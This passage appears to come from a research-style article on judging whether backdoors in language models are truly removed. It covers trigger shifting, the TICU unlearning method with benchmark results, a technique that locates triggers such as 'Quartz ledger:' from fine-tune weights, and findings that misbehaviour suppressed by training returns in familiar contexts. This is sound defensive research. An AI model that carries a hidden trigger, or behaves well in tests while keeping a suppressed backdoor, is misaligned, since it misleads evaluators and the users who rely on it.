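Even a test with the true trigger can miss a problem if it checks only for the original behaviour. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) discusses trigger shifting, in which the trigger no longer makes a classifier give the attacker's label but pushes it towards a different wrong one. This can happen when training only makes the attacker's label less likely, because the lost probability has to go to other labels and may not go to the right one.

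Their method, TICU, trains the classifier to treat a text the same way with and without the trigger. If $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities for the two versions, and $v$ and $v'$ are their hidden representations, TICU adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos(v, v')\big).$$

The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Another term keeps the weights close to their starting values.

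Chapagain and colleagues add the trigger to every test example and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. The table shows one case, in which an unusual sentence structure makes Llama-2-7B label film reviews as positive. NPO is an earlier method that trains the model to avoid the triggered answers.

| Model | Negative reviews labelled positive | Accuracy with the trigger |
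|---|---|---|
| After NPO | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| After TICU | 20.0% | 79.4% |
| Retrained on clean data | – | 79.0% |

NPO looks much better when judged only by the attacker's label, but its accuracy of 66.9% means that it mislabelled roughly 60% of the positive reviews, since the test set has about as many positive reviews as negative ones. The trigger had apparently started to make the model label reviews "negative", although NPO's accuracy varied widely between runs. The TICU model made about as many mistakes as the clean one, which also did poorly on the rewritten sentences.

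In 30 of 45 settings, TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did, but it still failed badly in some. When the same kind of trigger appeared in news stories, Mistral's accuracy was 46.8% after TICU, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

Comparison with a clean model improves on attack success rates because it can detect any effect of the trigger on accuracy. It doesn't solve the problem of unknown triggers, since TICU estimates the trigger from poisoned training data. The experiments also cover only classifiers. Chapagain and colleagues report no retraining after the repair, so a suppressed backdoor could pass as removed.

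A version of this test for chatbots would compare answers with and without the trigger, in both the repaired model and a clean one. The reward scores for the CalatheaOrnata backdoor don't include a clean model, so they cover only half of this comparison.

### Testing when nobody knows the trigger

Outside experiments, developers would have to find the trigger before they could run most of these tests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the early layers of a fine-tuned model and scores every token in the vocabulary. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Developers could then try likely completions until the backdoor fired. The researchers also planted decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest behaviour, to make sure the method didn't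 just pick out any unusual phrase. It would be safest to run such a search before the repair, because the repair might erase the traces of the trigger without fully removing the backdoor.

If the search fails, developers can at least test prompts that resemble the data they suspect. Owain Evans studies how training on a narrow kind of bad data can make a model misbehave more widely. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans tried to prevent or correct this by mixing in good data, fine-tuning the model afterwards, and giving it an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often reappeared when prompts resembled the context in which they had learned it.
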